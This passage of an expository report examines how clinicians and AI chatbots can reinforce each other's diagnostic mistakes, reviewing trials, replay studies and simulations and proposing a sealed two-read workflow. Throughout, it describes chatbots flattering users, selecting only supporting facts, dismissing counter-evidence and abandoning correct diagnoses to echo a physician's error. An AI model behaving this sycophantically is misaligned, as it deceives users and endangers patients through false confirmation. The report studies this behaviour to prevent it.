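With an honest chatbot (π = 0), such spirals were very rare. With one that always flattered (π = 1), half the users became convinced of the false answer, because users tended to end up believing whichever opinion they happened to voice first. The rate was already significantly above the honest baseline at π = 0.1.

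Preventing the chatbot from inventing facts reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A chatbot that reports only true facts can still select the ones that support the user's view. In the pneumonia case, an LLM could correctly list the fever, the cough and the patch on the X-ray but leave out any findings that point to a clot.

Chandra and colleagues then gave the user full knowledge of how the chatbot works except for the value of π, which the user had to infer from its replies. Spirals became much rarer. For π between 0.1 and 0.5, they still occurred significantly more often than with an honest chatbot. They became less frequent from about 0.6 because constant agreement is easy to detect, and a user who notices it stops learning from the chatbot and stays near 50%. Moderate sycophancy is harder to deal with because the chatbot is right often enough to be worth listening to.

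Oddly, when the two protections were combined, an informed user was more vulnerable to a chatbot that stuck to true facts than to one that made things up, presumably because selected facts leave fewer statistical traces. Warning doctors that AI tends to agree is therefore useful, but they can't tell from the warning which agreements to discount.

*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) presents a later model in which, beyond a critical threshold, sycophantic feedback amplifies a user's starting belief. The toy equations have a cruder threshold at αβ = 1. Both models suggest that a moderate reduction in deference on either side could have a large effect near the threshold but a small one far below it.

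Some evidence from real conversations suggests that people and chatbots influence each other. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people whose chats showed delusional beliefs, many of them about chatbots being sentient. A statistical model in which person and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which only the person influenced the chatbot. People had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot's messages, while its effect on theirs was weaker but lasted longer. On average, the largest accumulated influence was of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones.

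This was a selected group, drawn largely from a support community for people who felt chatbots had harmed them. The analysis also shows only that one side's messages help predict the other's, which does not prove that one causes the other.

### How diagnosis differs

These experiments and simulations differ from clinical practice. In the number game, the chatbot supplied all the new data, whereas a doctor can examine the patient and gives the LLM most of its facts. A doctor is also likely to ask a few questions rather than send thousands of messages, and starts with training and some idea of how common each disease is.

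The biggest difference is that a diagnosis can be checked against evidence that neither the doctor nor the LLM controls. A CT scan shows a clot whatever they have agreed on, and a patient with a wrong diagnosis may fail to improve on treatment. No scan can settle whether a chatbot is sentient, and *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots sometimes dismissed counter-evidence when users brought it up.

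A strong test can outweigh even badly inflated confidence. Suppose the doctor who believes pneumonia is 75% likely, when the correct figure is 53%, gets a negative test result with a likelihood ratio of 0.05. The doctor's probability falls to 13%, and the correct one to 5%. The doctor is still too confident, but would probably give up the diagnosis.

A test can break the loop only if someone orders it. A doctor who investigates further whenever a diagnosis is less than 70% certain would order the test at 53% but not at 75%, so the loop can prevent the test by raising the doctor's confidence. Agarwal and colleagues note that most of the chest conditions they studied have no definitive test, and that where one exists, whether a patient gets it depends on what the radiologist recommends.

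## Has the full loop been seen in clinicians working with AI?

No study appears to have followed a doctor's mistake through the full loop, into the AI's output and back to the doctor, who then becomes more confident in it, though a brief search could have missed one. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with signs that doctors and AI influenced each other.

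### A trial of two orders

In December 2024 and January 2025, 70 US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Nearly all were in internal medicine, and 39 were still in training. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so they are unlikely to have been in the model's training data. Goh and colleagues had used the same cases in their earlier trial, where ordinary GPT-4 did little to improve physicians' scores. In the new study, physicians used a version of GPT-4 that had been given detailed instructions for working alongside a doctor.

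The researchers randomly assigned each session of up to five physicians to one of two workflows. In the AI-first group (27 physicians, 108 cases), physicians pasted the case into the chat and read the model's answer before writing their own. In the AI-second group (43 physicians, 146 cases), physicians first wrote a full answer using ordinary references. They then pasted it into the chat with the case, read the model's analysis, and kept or revised their answer.

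Physicians had to give three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis, and up to three next steps. The model listed five diagnoses and seven next steps. It also produced a synthesis that listed where the physician and the model agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis. The AI-second group saw the synthesis directly after the model's analysis, while the AI-first group could ask for it. In about 10% of AI-second cases, the model left it out.

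Two physicians who did not know the group assignments marked each answer out of 19.

| Who answered | Average score | Gain over ordinary references (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians with ordinary references | 75% | – |
| Physicians, AI-second | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| Physicians, AI-first | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |
| The model alone | 87% | – |

The paper gives three figures for the model alone: 90% in the abstract, 87% in the results and a median of 89.5% in the discussion. The table uses 87% because that is the average reported with the statistical comparison. That average comes from only 30 of the model's answers and did not differ significantly from the scores of physicians who used AI.

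The trial had no separate group without AI. The 75% is the AI-second physicians' score on their first answers, before they opened the chat. Their rise to 82% therefore includes any gain from just going over the case again.

Overall, AI-first scored 3.0 points higher than AI-second, which could easily be chance (−1.7 to 7.6). The researchers had planned a trial that could detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which carry four of the 19 marks, AI-first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (1.1 to 16), or about a third of a mark. This was one of several secondary comparisons, and the t-test doesn't seem to account for each physician contributing several cases, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value of 0.026 suggests.

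If the advantage is real, the model may have given better answers when no physician had influenced it. Alternatively, physicians who had not yet written anything down may have been more willing to adopt the answer of a model that outscored them, which would be ordinary reliance on good advice. The trial does not separate these explanations because its two groups differed in both respects.

### Signs of influence in both directions

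The model was instructed to analyse the case "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input", but in the AI-second group the message already contained that input. The researcher who ran the sessions noticed signs in the transcripts that the model was not following the instruction, so the team went back to check.

They drew 29 AI-second encounters at random from two of the six cases, and 29 AI-first encounters from the same two. They then compared the model's lists from both groups with the AI-second physicians' first answers. The model produced the AI-first lists without any physician's opinion, so their overlap with those answers shows how much to expect by coincidence.

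The model's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 14 of the AI-second encounters (48%) and one of the AI-first encounters (3%). The model's list of next steps included all of the physician's in 52% of AI-second encounters and 24% of AI-first ones. Coincidence probably explains more of the overlap in next steps than in diagnoses, because the model listed seven next steps.

The check was unplanned and small, and GPT-4o decided which diagnoses counted as the same. Even so, 14 against one is hard to attribute to chance. The result is good evidence of content steering when real physicians type in their own opinions, but it doesn't show harm because the researchers did not report whether the repeated diagnoses were right.

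The AI influenced the physicians too. In the AI-second group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8%), nearly always by a single mark. Fourteen of the 43 physicians typed only the required case and answer, but all 14 changed something after reading the reply. Afterwards, 96% of one group and 97% of the other agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their differential.

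The 12 cases whose score fell look more like one-way over-reliance than a loop. A loop leaves a wrong answer unchanged, so any evidence of one would be among the 83 cases whose score did not change.

Most of those 83 cases had full marks throughout. Before the physicians saw the AI, 61 cases had full marks, and at most 12 of them can have lost marks, which leaves 22 to 34 cases that had room to improve and did not. Some of these may have been loops. In others, the physician may have ignored a good suggestion, or the model may have missed the same point independently of the physician.

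Each physician rated their confidence only once, after finishing all the cases, so the ratings cannot separate these possibilities. Scores had also gone up, so greater confidence was reasonable on the whole.

### Replaying the physicians' own mistakes

Lopez and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the trial, later gave GPT-4o physicians' answers from that trial. They used 92 answers from 28 physicians, numbers that match neither group in the published trial. For each answer, they ran the model 20 times with the case alone and 20 times with the physician's answer added.

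For 67 of the answers, the model listed at least three of the physician's diagnoses in 8.3% of runs when working alone and in 79.4% when the prompt included the physician's answer. For next steps, the share rose from 12.6% to 75.2%. This is a stronger test than the trial's own check because it covers all six cases and compares the same model on the same case with and without the physician's answer.

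The remaining 25 answers are more informative about the loop. In each, the physician's list lacked the correct diagnosis and the next steps left out what was needed to reach it. Physicians made these mistakes during the trial. The table shows how often GPT-4o's list included the correct diagnosis.

| Case | Mistaken answers | Model alone | Model with the physician's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
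| 1 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 100% | 77.5% |
| 5 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 9 | 90% | 2.2% |

Nine of the 14 physicians who answered case 6 made this kind of mistake. GPT-4o on its own would have shown them the correct diagnosis nine times out of ten, but when given their answers, it listed that diagnosis in only four of 180 runs. In case 2, eight physicians missed a diagnosis that the model listed in every run, whatever they had written, so it would have worked as a safety net there. Across all 25 mistaken answers, the share of runs that included the correct diagnosis fell from 96% without the physicians' answers to 61% with them.

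It isn't clear why case 6 went so badly. It is the only one of the five cases in which GPT-4o sometimes missed the diagnosis when working alone, so the model may be easier to sway when the findings are less decisive, but one case isn't enough to tell. GPT-4o is also an old model, and it was among the most easily swayed in the same researchers' tests on NEJM cases.

No physician read these replies, and Lopez and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not measure how the model's behaviour feeds back into human decisions. In their study of dental radiology, Geduk and colleagues describe a possible "reciprocal reinforcement loop" between clinician and model, but they also tested only the models.

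### What a reanalysis could still show

Much of the data needed to trace a loop may already exist. Everett and colleagues kept full transcripts and scored the AI-second physicians' answers before and after the AI's reply. Someone could take the physicians who got case 6 wrong, read what the AI told them, and see what they did next. Rerunning the model without each physician's answer would show which replies that answer had probably changed.

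A reanalysis could show that a physician kept a wrong answer after reading the AI's reply, but not that the physician grew more confident in it, because the trial did not report confidence case by case. It also could not show whether the AI's repeating the wrong answer made a difference, since the physician might have kept it anyway. Testing that requires a comparison with similar physicians who made the same mistake but then read a reply that their mistake had not influenced.

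### When an AI agrees with a mistake by coincidence

Some research covers the last step of the loop, where an AI agrees with a clinician who is wrong. *AI and XAI second opinion*, an article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* (XAI is AI that explains its output), calls this false confirmation. In a doctoral thesis, Rosenbacke (2025) contrasts it with errors that begin in disagreement, when a clinician who is wrong ignores a correct AI or a clinician who is right is persuaded by an incorrect one. In a loop, a model that would have contradicted the clinician's mistake repeats it instead, so what would have been a disagreement becomes false confirmation.

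The journal article describes a dispute in which the distinction matters. Kempt and Nagel accept AI as a second opinion unless it clearly diverges from the first physician's view, while Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion whether or not the AI agrees. Under Kempt and Nagel's rule, a model that defers to the physician would seldom trigger the extra check, least of all in the cases where it had deferred.

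In one of Rosenbacke's studies, medical professionals assessed the risk of recurring ear infections with help from an AI. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) reports that almost none of the physicians revised a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed, and that such cases made up two thirds of all the errors. That share is striking, but it depends on how often the physician and the AI happened to err together. Physicians also have little reason to revise a diagnosis when they hear nothing new, so some of these mistakes would have survived without any AI.

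Rosbach and colleagues measured the effect of agreement more directly, apparently in the same experiment with 28 pathology experts described earlier. They selected judgements in which an expert's estimate of the share of tumour cells was wrong by more than five percentage points both before and after seeing the AI's prediction. They then estimated how much weight the experts gave to their own initial estimate and to the AI's prediction in their final estimate.

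| AI's prediction | Weight on the expert's first estimate | Weight on the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within 15 points of the first estimate, and wrong in the same direction | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| More than 15 points away | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The experts seem to have relied on the AI more when it made the same mistake they did. Rosbach and colleagues also report that experts' confidence generally increased when the AI's output matched their earlier judgement. They cite similar findings, including work by Bashkirova and Krpan in which practitioners favoured AI outputs that agreed with their own professional opinion.

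The weights are less reliable than they appear, because the influence of the expert's estimate on the final figure is hard to separate statistically from the AI's when the two estimates are close together. The researchers also required the expert and the AI to be wrong in the same direction in the first group but not in the second, so the groups differ in more than the distance between the estimates. The researchers had expected time pressure to strengthen the effect, but it appeared to weaken it.

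The software in this experiment never received the experts' estimates, so any agreement was a coincidence. If coincidental agreement makes people more confident in a mistake, agreement caused by their own message probably does too, but this is an inference that nobody seems to have measured.

### The slower route through the record

A loop can also run from one doctor's note through an AI summary to the next doctor, as the first section described. Researchers have measured parts of this route, but the full loop is still only a predicted risk.

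Ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, may bring more provisional opinions into the record. In *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation in England, some clinicians said that the scribe did not capture the reasoning behind their questions well. Several had started thinking aloud so that it would record their emerging assessments accurately. A suspicion that a doctor might once have kept private could therefore end up in the note. A few users also found that the automated summaries did not remind them of the consultation the way their own notes did, which would leave them with less to check a summary against.

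Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci's experiment with planted diagnoses is still the best measurement of the next step, from note to summary. Its summaries spread a suspected diagnosis more than they made it sound more certain.

Summaries can make an entry sound firmer, though. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, gives an example in which the AI wrote that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication because of "worsening control". In fact, the doctor had raised the dose because the patient was tolerating it, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that measures control. Another doctor could easily take "worsening control" for a finding. But the AI was not obviously worse than people at this task. Clinicians who rated the summaries found 11 inaccuracies in the AI's and 12 in those written by clinicians.

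The last step is the summary's effect on the next doctor. Ly, Shekelle and Song's study of triage notes suggests that an early note can affect the next doctor, but nurses wrote those notes, not an AI. The evidence on AI summaries is mainly people's concerns. For example, participants in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* feared that summaries would unduly influence clinical reasoning.

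*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* reports more favourable results from a pilot study. Physicians who relied on AI summaries of heart failure patients' records, with key details linked to the original documents, often finished reviewing the charts faster and with no loss of accuracy. The pilot did not test whether the summaries pass on a colleague's mistake.

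*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a 2026 review, finds less evidence on outcomes for AI summaries than for ambient scribes. It recommends that summaries name their source documents and dates, and separate documented facts from the AI's interpretation. This could weaken a loop that runs through the medical record, because a doctor could see that three mentions of pneumonia all came from one colleague's hunch.

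### A trial that could isolate the loop

Everett's two groups differed in two ways. Physicians in the AI-second group committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and the model received that answer. Neither happened in the AI-first group. A trial with four groups could vary the two conditions separately.

| | Model does not see the clinician's opinion | Model sees the clinician's opinion |
| --- | --- | --- |
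| Clinician does not commit first | Similar to Everett's AI-first | An everyday chat ("probably pneumonia, what else?") |
| Clinician commits first | Two independent first reads | Similar to Everett's AI-second |

Every clinician in the trial would type a one-line impression along with the question. The software would then randomly assign the case to one of four groups. Depending on the group, it would either pass the impression to the model or remove it, and either show the reply immediately or first prompt the clinician to record a full answer. Because this random assignment happens after the clinician types the impression, wrong impressions should be about equally common in all four groups.

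Clinicians would know about the two possibilities but not which one applied, so the model would need instructions not to mention the impression in its reply. A weakness of this design is that even one typed line is a small commitment, so the study would compare a light commitment with a full one.

The main analysis would use the cases in which the impression was wrong. Let W be the share of those cases in which the clinician finishes with the same wrong diagnosis. Then

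effect of showing the model the opinion = W(model sees it) − W(model does not see it).

Comparing this between clinicians who did and did not commit first would show whether committing protects them or makes them harder to correct. The next section covers other studies of reading order, which are also relevant to that question.

A higher W would show that more mistakes survive, but a loop also requires the clinician to become surer. The trial should therefore measure several other things:

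- The probability that the clinician finally gives to the wrong diagnosis. Comparing this between groups avoids asking for an initial rating, which would itself be a commitment.
- Whether the clinician orders the test that would reveal the mistake. The cases would release results only on request.
- How the model answers the same case with and without the impression, using extra runs that the clinician never sees. These would show which replies the impression had changed.
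- The likelihood ratio of agreement between clinician and model, which deference should lower.
- Accuracy when the first impression is right, since hiding a good opinion from the model may have a cost.

The extra runs should measure every move towards the clinician's mistake, including those in which the model's original answer was also wrong. In the study by Geduk and colleagues, ChatGPT adopted the radiologist's wrong diagnosis in about 44% of the cases where it had already given a different wrong diagnosis. These changes didn't affect its accuracy, because both answers were wrong, but they made it appear to confirm the radiologist's view.

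Such a trial would have to be much larger than Everett's. Suppose 50% of wrong impressions persist when the model isn't shown them and 65% persist when it is. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 170 wrong impressions in each group, or 340 in all. About 27% (25 of 92) of the answers that Lopez and colleagues replayed lacked the correct diagnosis and the steps to reach it. At that rate, the trial would need roughly 1,250 cases, about five times Everett's 254. It would need still more because each clinician would contribute several cases. Testing whether commitment changes the effect would take about four times as many cases if that change were as large as the effect itself.

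Harder cases would reduce the number needed. If clinicians erred as often on every case as they did on case 6, about 530 would be enough, but the resulting rates would be a poor guide to those for ordinary patients. The choice of model also matters. Gemini 3 Pro barely changed its answers in response to a misleading clinician in the NEJM experiment, so a trial using it might find no loop even if clinicians would readily complete one.

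## Who should read the case first?

An AI can't anchor a clinician who has already written down a diagnosis. But if the clinician then pastes that diagnosis into the chat, as Everett and colleagues required in their AI-second group, the model's answer can shift towards it. If the AI reads the case first, it works from the facts without knowing the clinician's opinion, but the clinician then starts with the AI's answer in mind. Preventing both kinds of influence requires two independent first reads, in which the clinician and the AI each record an answer before seeing the other's.

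In the invented pneumonia case, asking the model first would have helped, because it ranked embolism second when given only the facts. But if the model had missed the embolism, a doctor who might have thought of it unaided could have settled for the model's list.

### The second-reader rule

With computer-aided detection (CAD), radiologists faced only half of this problem. The traditional safeguard was to use the software as a second reader. The radiologist examines the images unaided and reaches a view before turning on the software's marks and rechecking the marked places. In the strict form of this rule, the radiologist may add a suspicion because of a mark but may not drop one because a mark is missing. Alberdi and colleagues suspected that some of their readers had dropped suspicions for that reason.

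The rule relies on discipline. If no system records the unaided read, a radiologist in a hurry can turn the marks on straight away, and nobody could tell from the final report.

With conventional CAD, having the radiologist read the case first kept the two readings separate, because the software could not receive the radiologist's view. If a hospital applied the same rule to a chatbot, the clinician would still form a view without the model's influence, but that view could then influence the model.

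### What committing first changes

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two reading orders among 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI gave every finding a confidence score and flagged those that scored 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and flags from the start. The other eight recorded provisional answers, then revealed the AI's output and could revise their answers.

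The correct answer for each finding was the majority view of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the image earlier. The researchers favoured images that those radiologists had disagreed on, because people are easier to influence on hard cases.

A score of 61% is hardly better evidence than a score of 59%, so if radiologists report a finding much more often when its score is just above the threshold than just below it, the flag itself is probably responsible. A flag raised the chance that a radiologist would report a finding by 24 percentage points in the one-step group and 11 in the two-step group.

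Two-step readers revised only 70 of 10,560 judgements, and only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. In 47 of these revisions, they added a finding that the AI had flagged. That is about 4% of the flagged findings they assessed, which seems too few to explain an 11-point jump. Part of the jump may come from the statistical method, for example if the radiologists' own suspicions rose steeply around that score. The same distortion should affect both groups, so the 13-point difference between them is more trustworthy than either figure alone.

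| | One step | Two steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings (AI alone: 94%) | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which the radiologist found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The correct answers are most reliable for the clearer findings, on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least. On those findings, committing first lowered accuracy by two points when the AI was right and raised it by four when the AI was wrong. At those rates, the two-step order is more accurate only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings. The differences are small enough to be chance, but the trade-off makes sense. Committing first made radiologists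 less likely to follow the AI whether or not it was right, and an AI that outperforms its users is usually worth following.

The reading order also affects whether radiologists want a second opinion. When one-step readers and the AI both reported a finding, the readers wanted a colleague's opinion 1% of the time, compared with 3% for two-step readers. When readers reported a finding the AI had not flagged, one-step readers wanted a second opinion 11% of the time and two-step readers 6%. Radiologists who saw the AI first therefore seem to have treated its agreement as a reason to skip a check and its disagreement as a reason to seek one. That is sensible if the radiologist and the AI reached the same finding independently, but some of these radiologists agreed because of the AI's flag. The evidence is thin, though, since some participants never asked for a second opinion.

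The flags had little influence on findings that need immediate care. One-step readers reported 67% of the flagged critical findings and two-step readers 65%. For the other flagged findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into critical findings, but they chose this comparison after seeing the main results. Their participants also were given no clinical history and only one image per animal, and knew their answers would not affect treatment.

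### Committing first and following the AI anyway

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested deciding first as one of three cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that interrupt quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision. Medicine already uses others, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. The 199 participants were members of the public who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing conditions, participants had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

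When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion right away chose the wrong ingredient it suggested 64% of the time. Forcing reduced this to 48%, but only 27% of answers in the forcing conditions were right on those questions, compared with 49% among people who had no AI. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly in their results. Participants who decided first began in the same position as people without AI, so about half of their first answers were presumably right. Many of them must therefore have found the right ingredient and then abandoned it when the AI disagreed.

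Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, forcing made almost no difference (57% correct against 56%). People apparently resisted enough good advice to cancel out the gain from resisting bad advice, much as in the veterinary study. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, and those who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than those who don't. Identifying carbohydrates is very different from diagnosis, and doctors know far more about medicine than these participants knew about carbohydrates.

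But doctors can also change their diagnoses substantially after committing to them. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, built PULSE, an LLM-based system that generates several lists of possible diagnoses, searches the medical literature for the leading candidates, and then revises its ranking. They tested it on 82 difficult endocrinology cases (hormone disorders). Five junior specialists worked serially, diagnosing each case alone and then reviewing PULSE's output. Three other junior specialists and three residents worked concurrently, with the output available from the start. PULSE generated its answers from the case alone, so the serial workflow was close to two independent first reads followed by a comparison.

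Working alone, the serial specialists put the correct diagnosis first in 35% of cases on average, while PULSE did so in 57%. After seeing PULSE's output, individual specialists did so in 48% to 56% of cases. They corrected 35.4% to 47.2% of their wrong diagnoses, and Huang and colleagues report that these corrections outweighed the harmful switches for every specialist.

The researchers describe harmful switches as rare, but their other figures suggest that they were fairly common. If the specialists had corrected about 41% of their wrong diagnoses, the middle of the reported range, and kept all their correct ones, accuracy would have risen from 35% to about 62%. It rose to only about 52%, which suggests that they gave up correct diagnoses in about 10% of cases, or more than a quarter of those they had started with. This estimate is rough because the true averages may not lie in the middle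 of the ranges.

In this study, the serial specialists ended up closer to the AI's answer than the concurrent specialists, who saw it from the start. A simple account of anchoring predicts the opposite. The correlation between PULSE's results and the physicians' final ones, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.72 to 0.88 for the serial specialists, 0.29 to 0.60 for the concurrent specialists and 0.39 to 0.75 for the residents. Accuracy was similar in the two workflows, at 45% to 60% for the concurrent specialists and 49% to 62% for the residents.

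This comparison can't show which order makes doctors follow an AI more. Half of the concurrent group were residents, who are less experienced, while the serial group had none. Excluding the residents makes the groups more alike but leaves three people in the concurrent group. The serial specialists also considered every case twice.

The serial specialists and the two-step veterinary radiologists both recorded an answer before seeing the AI's output, but the specialists changed their answers readily and the radiologists hardly at all. The specialists had more reason to change, because they were wrong in about two thirds of their cases and PULSE was considerably better than they were. The radiologists were right about 90% of the time, and the AI gave them only a score. Recording a first answer therefore does not seem to make people stubborn in every setting.

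The serial specialists' final diagnoses agreed with PULSE's so often that they were a poor check on it. Their first diagnoses were still independent of its output, so a hospital that wants to know whether two separate readers reached the same conclusion has to compare those with PULSE's.

### Does either order make doctors more accurate?

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports an experiment in which physicians thought aloud while making diagnoses. Some received AI advice along with the clinical information, some received it after making an initial diagnosis, and some received none. Physicians who received the advice after an initial diagnosis did best, and those who received none did worst. The group that received it afterwards was also better at telling correct advice from incorrect, and gained more from good advice that contradicted an initial diagnosis. The researchers attribute this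 to physicians in that group working through the clinical information more thoroughly and paying closer attention to the AI's reasons.

That result conflicts with the small, uncertain advantage for AI-first in Everett's trial. One possible reason is that Everett's AI-second physicians received advice from a model that had already read their answers, so its advice may have added less. Fogliato's radiologists were about equally accurate in both orders. The experiments do not show that either order reliably makes clinicians more accurate. The better argument for separate reads is that agreement between them is much stronger evidence than agreement after one reader has seen the other's answer, as in the earlier worked example.

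### How to seal both reads

A workflow that protects both parties needs software to enforce it, because a clinician in a hurry will be tempted to look early. It could work like this:

1. **Collect the facts.** The software takes the history, examination findings and test results from the patient's record and leaves out any diagnoses. The clinician can add findings but not opinions.
2. **Record the clinician's answer.** The clinician writes a ranked list of possible diagnoses, a probability for the first one, and the next test to order. The software locks the answer and stamps it with the time.
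3. **Run the model separately.** The model receives the facts in a fresh session, with a standard question and nothing from the clinician's answer. It can do this while the clinician is still working, as long as its output stays hidden.
4. **Reveal both together.** Neither answer appears to the other party until the software has locked both.
5. **Log every change.** The clinician can now revise anything. The software keeps the first answer, the new answer and the reason for the change.

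In the pneumonia case, the doctor would lock in pneumonia, perhaps at 75%, and then see a list with pulmonary embolism in second place and a recommendation to rule it out. The model's top diagnosis would still match the doctor's, but the doctor would also see a warning that appeared in the ordinary chat only as one line in fifth place.

Researchers who test models already use fresh sessions. *"This Is a Quiz" Premise Input*, a study of 150 published neuroradiology cases, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each case in an independent session so that earlier inputs could not influence later ones. It tested whether the models did better when told that the cases were quiz questions for experienced radiologists, and according to its title, accuracy was higher. If a sentence about where a case comes from can affect the diagnosis, the question in step 3 should be the same for every patient, and the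 clinician should not be able to reword it.

The reason in step 5 should refer to something about the patient. "I had overlooked the swollen leg" is a good reason to raise the probability of a clot, and another doctor can check it. "The AI also thought of it" may be a good reason too, but only if the model's answer was independent. The log should also include changes in confidence, since a doctor in a loop can become surer without changing the diagnosis.

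A doctor without special software can do a simpler version by writing down their own diagnosis, entering only the facts of the case into a new chat, and comparing the model's diagnoses with their own. Lopez and colleagues recommend giving the most conformist models only the facts, without the doctor's diagnosis. The manual version is weaker because the doctor chooses which facts to enter after forming an opinion.

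### How opinions leak through

Keeping the clinician's answer out of the prompt is not enough if the same opinion appears elsewhere in the case, for instance in a referral with the request "confirm pneumonia". Software could pass on the symptoms from the referral and replace the request with a neutral question, such as "What does the image show?"

Clinicians' suspicions are harder to remove from earlier notes, because the notes also contain details that no test result records, such as how ill the patient looked. Deleting the notes would make the model's reading more independent but less well informed. Another LLM could remove the diagnoses and keep the observations, but it would have to recognise opinions phrased as facts, such as "typical pneumonic cough", which is partly an observation and partly a diagnosis.

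Even a record with no diagnosis can reveal the clinician's view. A patient who is already on antibiotics probably has a doctor who suspects an infection, and an order for a CT scan of the lung arteries suggests that someone is worried about a clot. But the model may need information about a treatment to interpret the patient's response to it. The best solution is often to run the model before the clinician has ordered much, and again when results arrive.

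Selective summaries may be the most serious way a doctor's view reaches the model, because they can contain nothing false and no stated opinion. A doctor who suspects pneumonia will naturally mention the cough, the fever and the patch on the X-ray, but may leave out a recent long flight that would suggest a clot. The model can then reasonably rank pneumonia first. Taking the facts directly from the record helps, but the record may not mention travel if the doctor thought of pneumonia early and never asked. Asking a standard set of questions before the doctor forms a view would protect against this better than any change to the prompt.

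Shared chat history can undo the separation too. If the doctor discussed the patient earlier in the same conversation, the model still has that discussion when it receives a neutrally worded question. Some chatbots also carry information between conversations, so starting a new one may not be enough. A hospital system can start each first read with no stored memory, but this is harder to guarantee on a doctor's own account.

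The AI's opinion can also reach the clinician before the first read, through a mark on an image or an AI-written summary at the top of the chart. Software that moves urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's queue has the same effect without showing a diagnosis, because the radiologist can infer from a scan's position that the software judged it urgent.

A hospital can check whether the clinician's opinion is leaking to the model by running the model on a sample of cases twice, once with the usual file and once after a person has removed every trace of that opinion. If the usual file shifts the answers toward the clinician's opinion more often than two identical runs differ by chance, the opinion is leaking. This test would miss facts that were never recorded.

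Even with no leaks, a misleading X-ray can still fool both parties.

### What it costs

The most obvious risk is that clinicians will reject correct advice. Fogliato's two-step readers changed their answer only about one in 20 times when they disagreed with an AI that was more accurate than they were. People may also become attached to an answer they have recorded. Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that people regret a poor outcome more after reversing a decision, even when reversals improve results overall.

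The same worry applies when clinicians form a first impression without writing it down. Sánchez notes that Goh and colleagues suggested two explanations for why access to GPT-4 did not help their physicians. The physicians may have anchored on their initial differential, and they may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. Nobody has tested either explanation. If they are right, doctors become attached to an opinion when they form it, and a lock only makes that attachment visible.

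Asking for a ranked list with probabilities may reduce attachment to a first answer, because moving a diagnosis from 15% to 40% feels less like admitting a mistake than replacing one answer with another. This is a guess, but a trial could easily test it. Requiring a reason for rejecting the AI's leading suggestion, as well as for accepting it, might also help. Fogliato and colleagues propose something similar for when a radiologist disagrees with a confident AI about a critical finding.

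In the veterinary study, radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image whether or not they committed to a reading first. But some were several times faster than others, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed among 19 people. The two-step group did feel slower, rating the AI 2.5 on a seven-point scale for making them faster, compared with 4.2 in the one-step group.

Those radiologists also had to fill in the same form in both workflows. A doctor who normally types one line into a chatbot would have more work with software that required a ranked list with probabilities. Running the model in the background shortens the wait, but the doctor still has to write the list. In an emergency, even a minute may be too long, and a first answer of a few words would have to do. If the procedure becomes too tiresome, doctors will use an ordinary chatbot on their phones, which has no safeguard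 against either the doctor or the AI deferring to the other.

Sealing also withholds the clinician's reasoning from the model, and that reasoning can be valuable. *Physician input improves generative artificial intelligence models' diagnostic performance in solving complex clinical cases* (Lam, Calvo Latorre and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 35 consecutive case records from Massachusetts General Hospital, dated November 2023 to September 2024. The models listed the correct diagnosis more often, and put it first more often, when they were given the pooled differentials of several resident physicians. The residents also improved after seeing the list from OpenAI's o1, the best of the five models.

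A single physician's list had a less reliable effect, sometimes improving a model's performance and sometimes worsening it. Pooling probably helps because one resident lists what another has overlooked, which makes the model less likely to repeat any one person's omissions. In everyday use, the model usually receives only one clinician's opinion, so withholding it gives up an inconsistent benefit, though this is still a loss when the clinician is an expert who has noticed something important.

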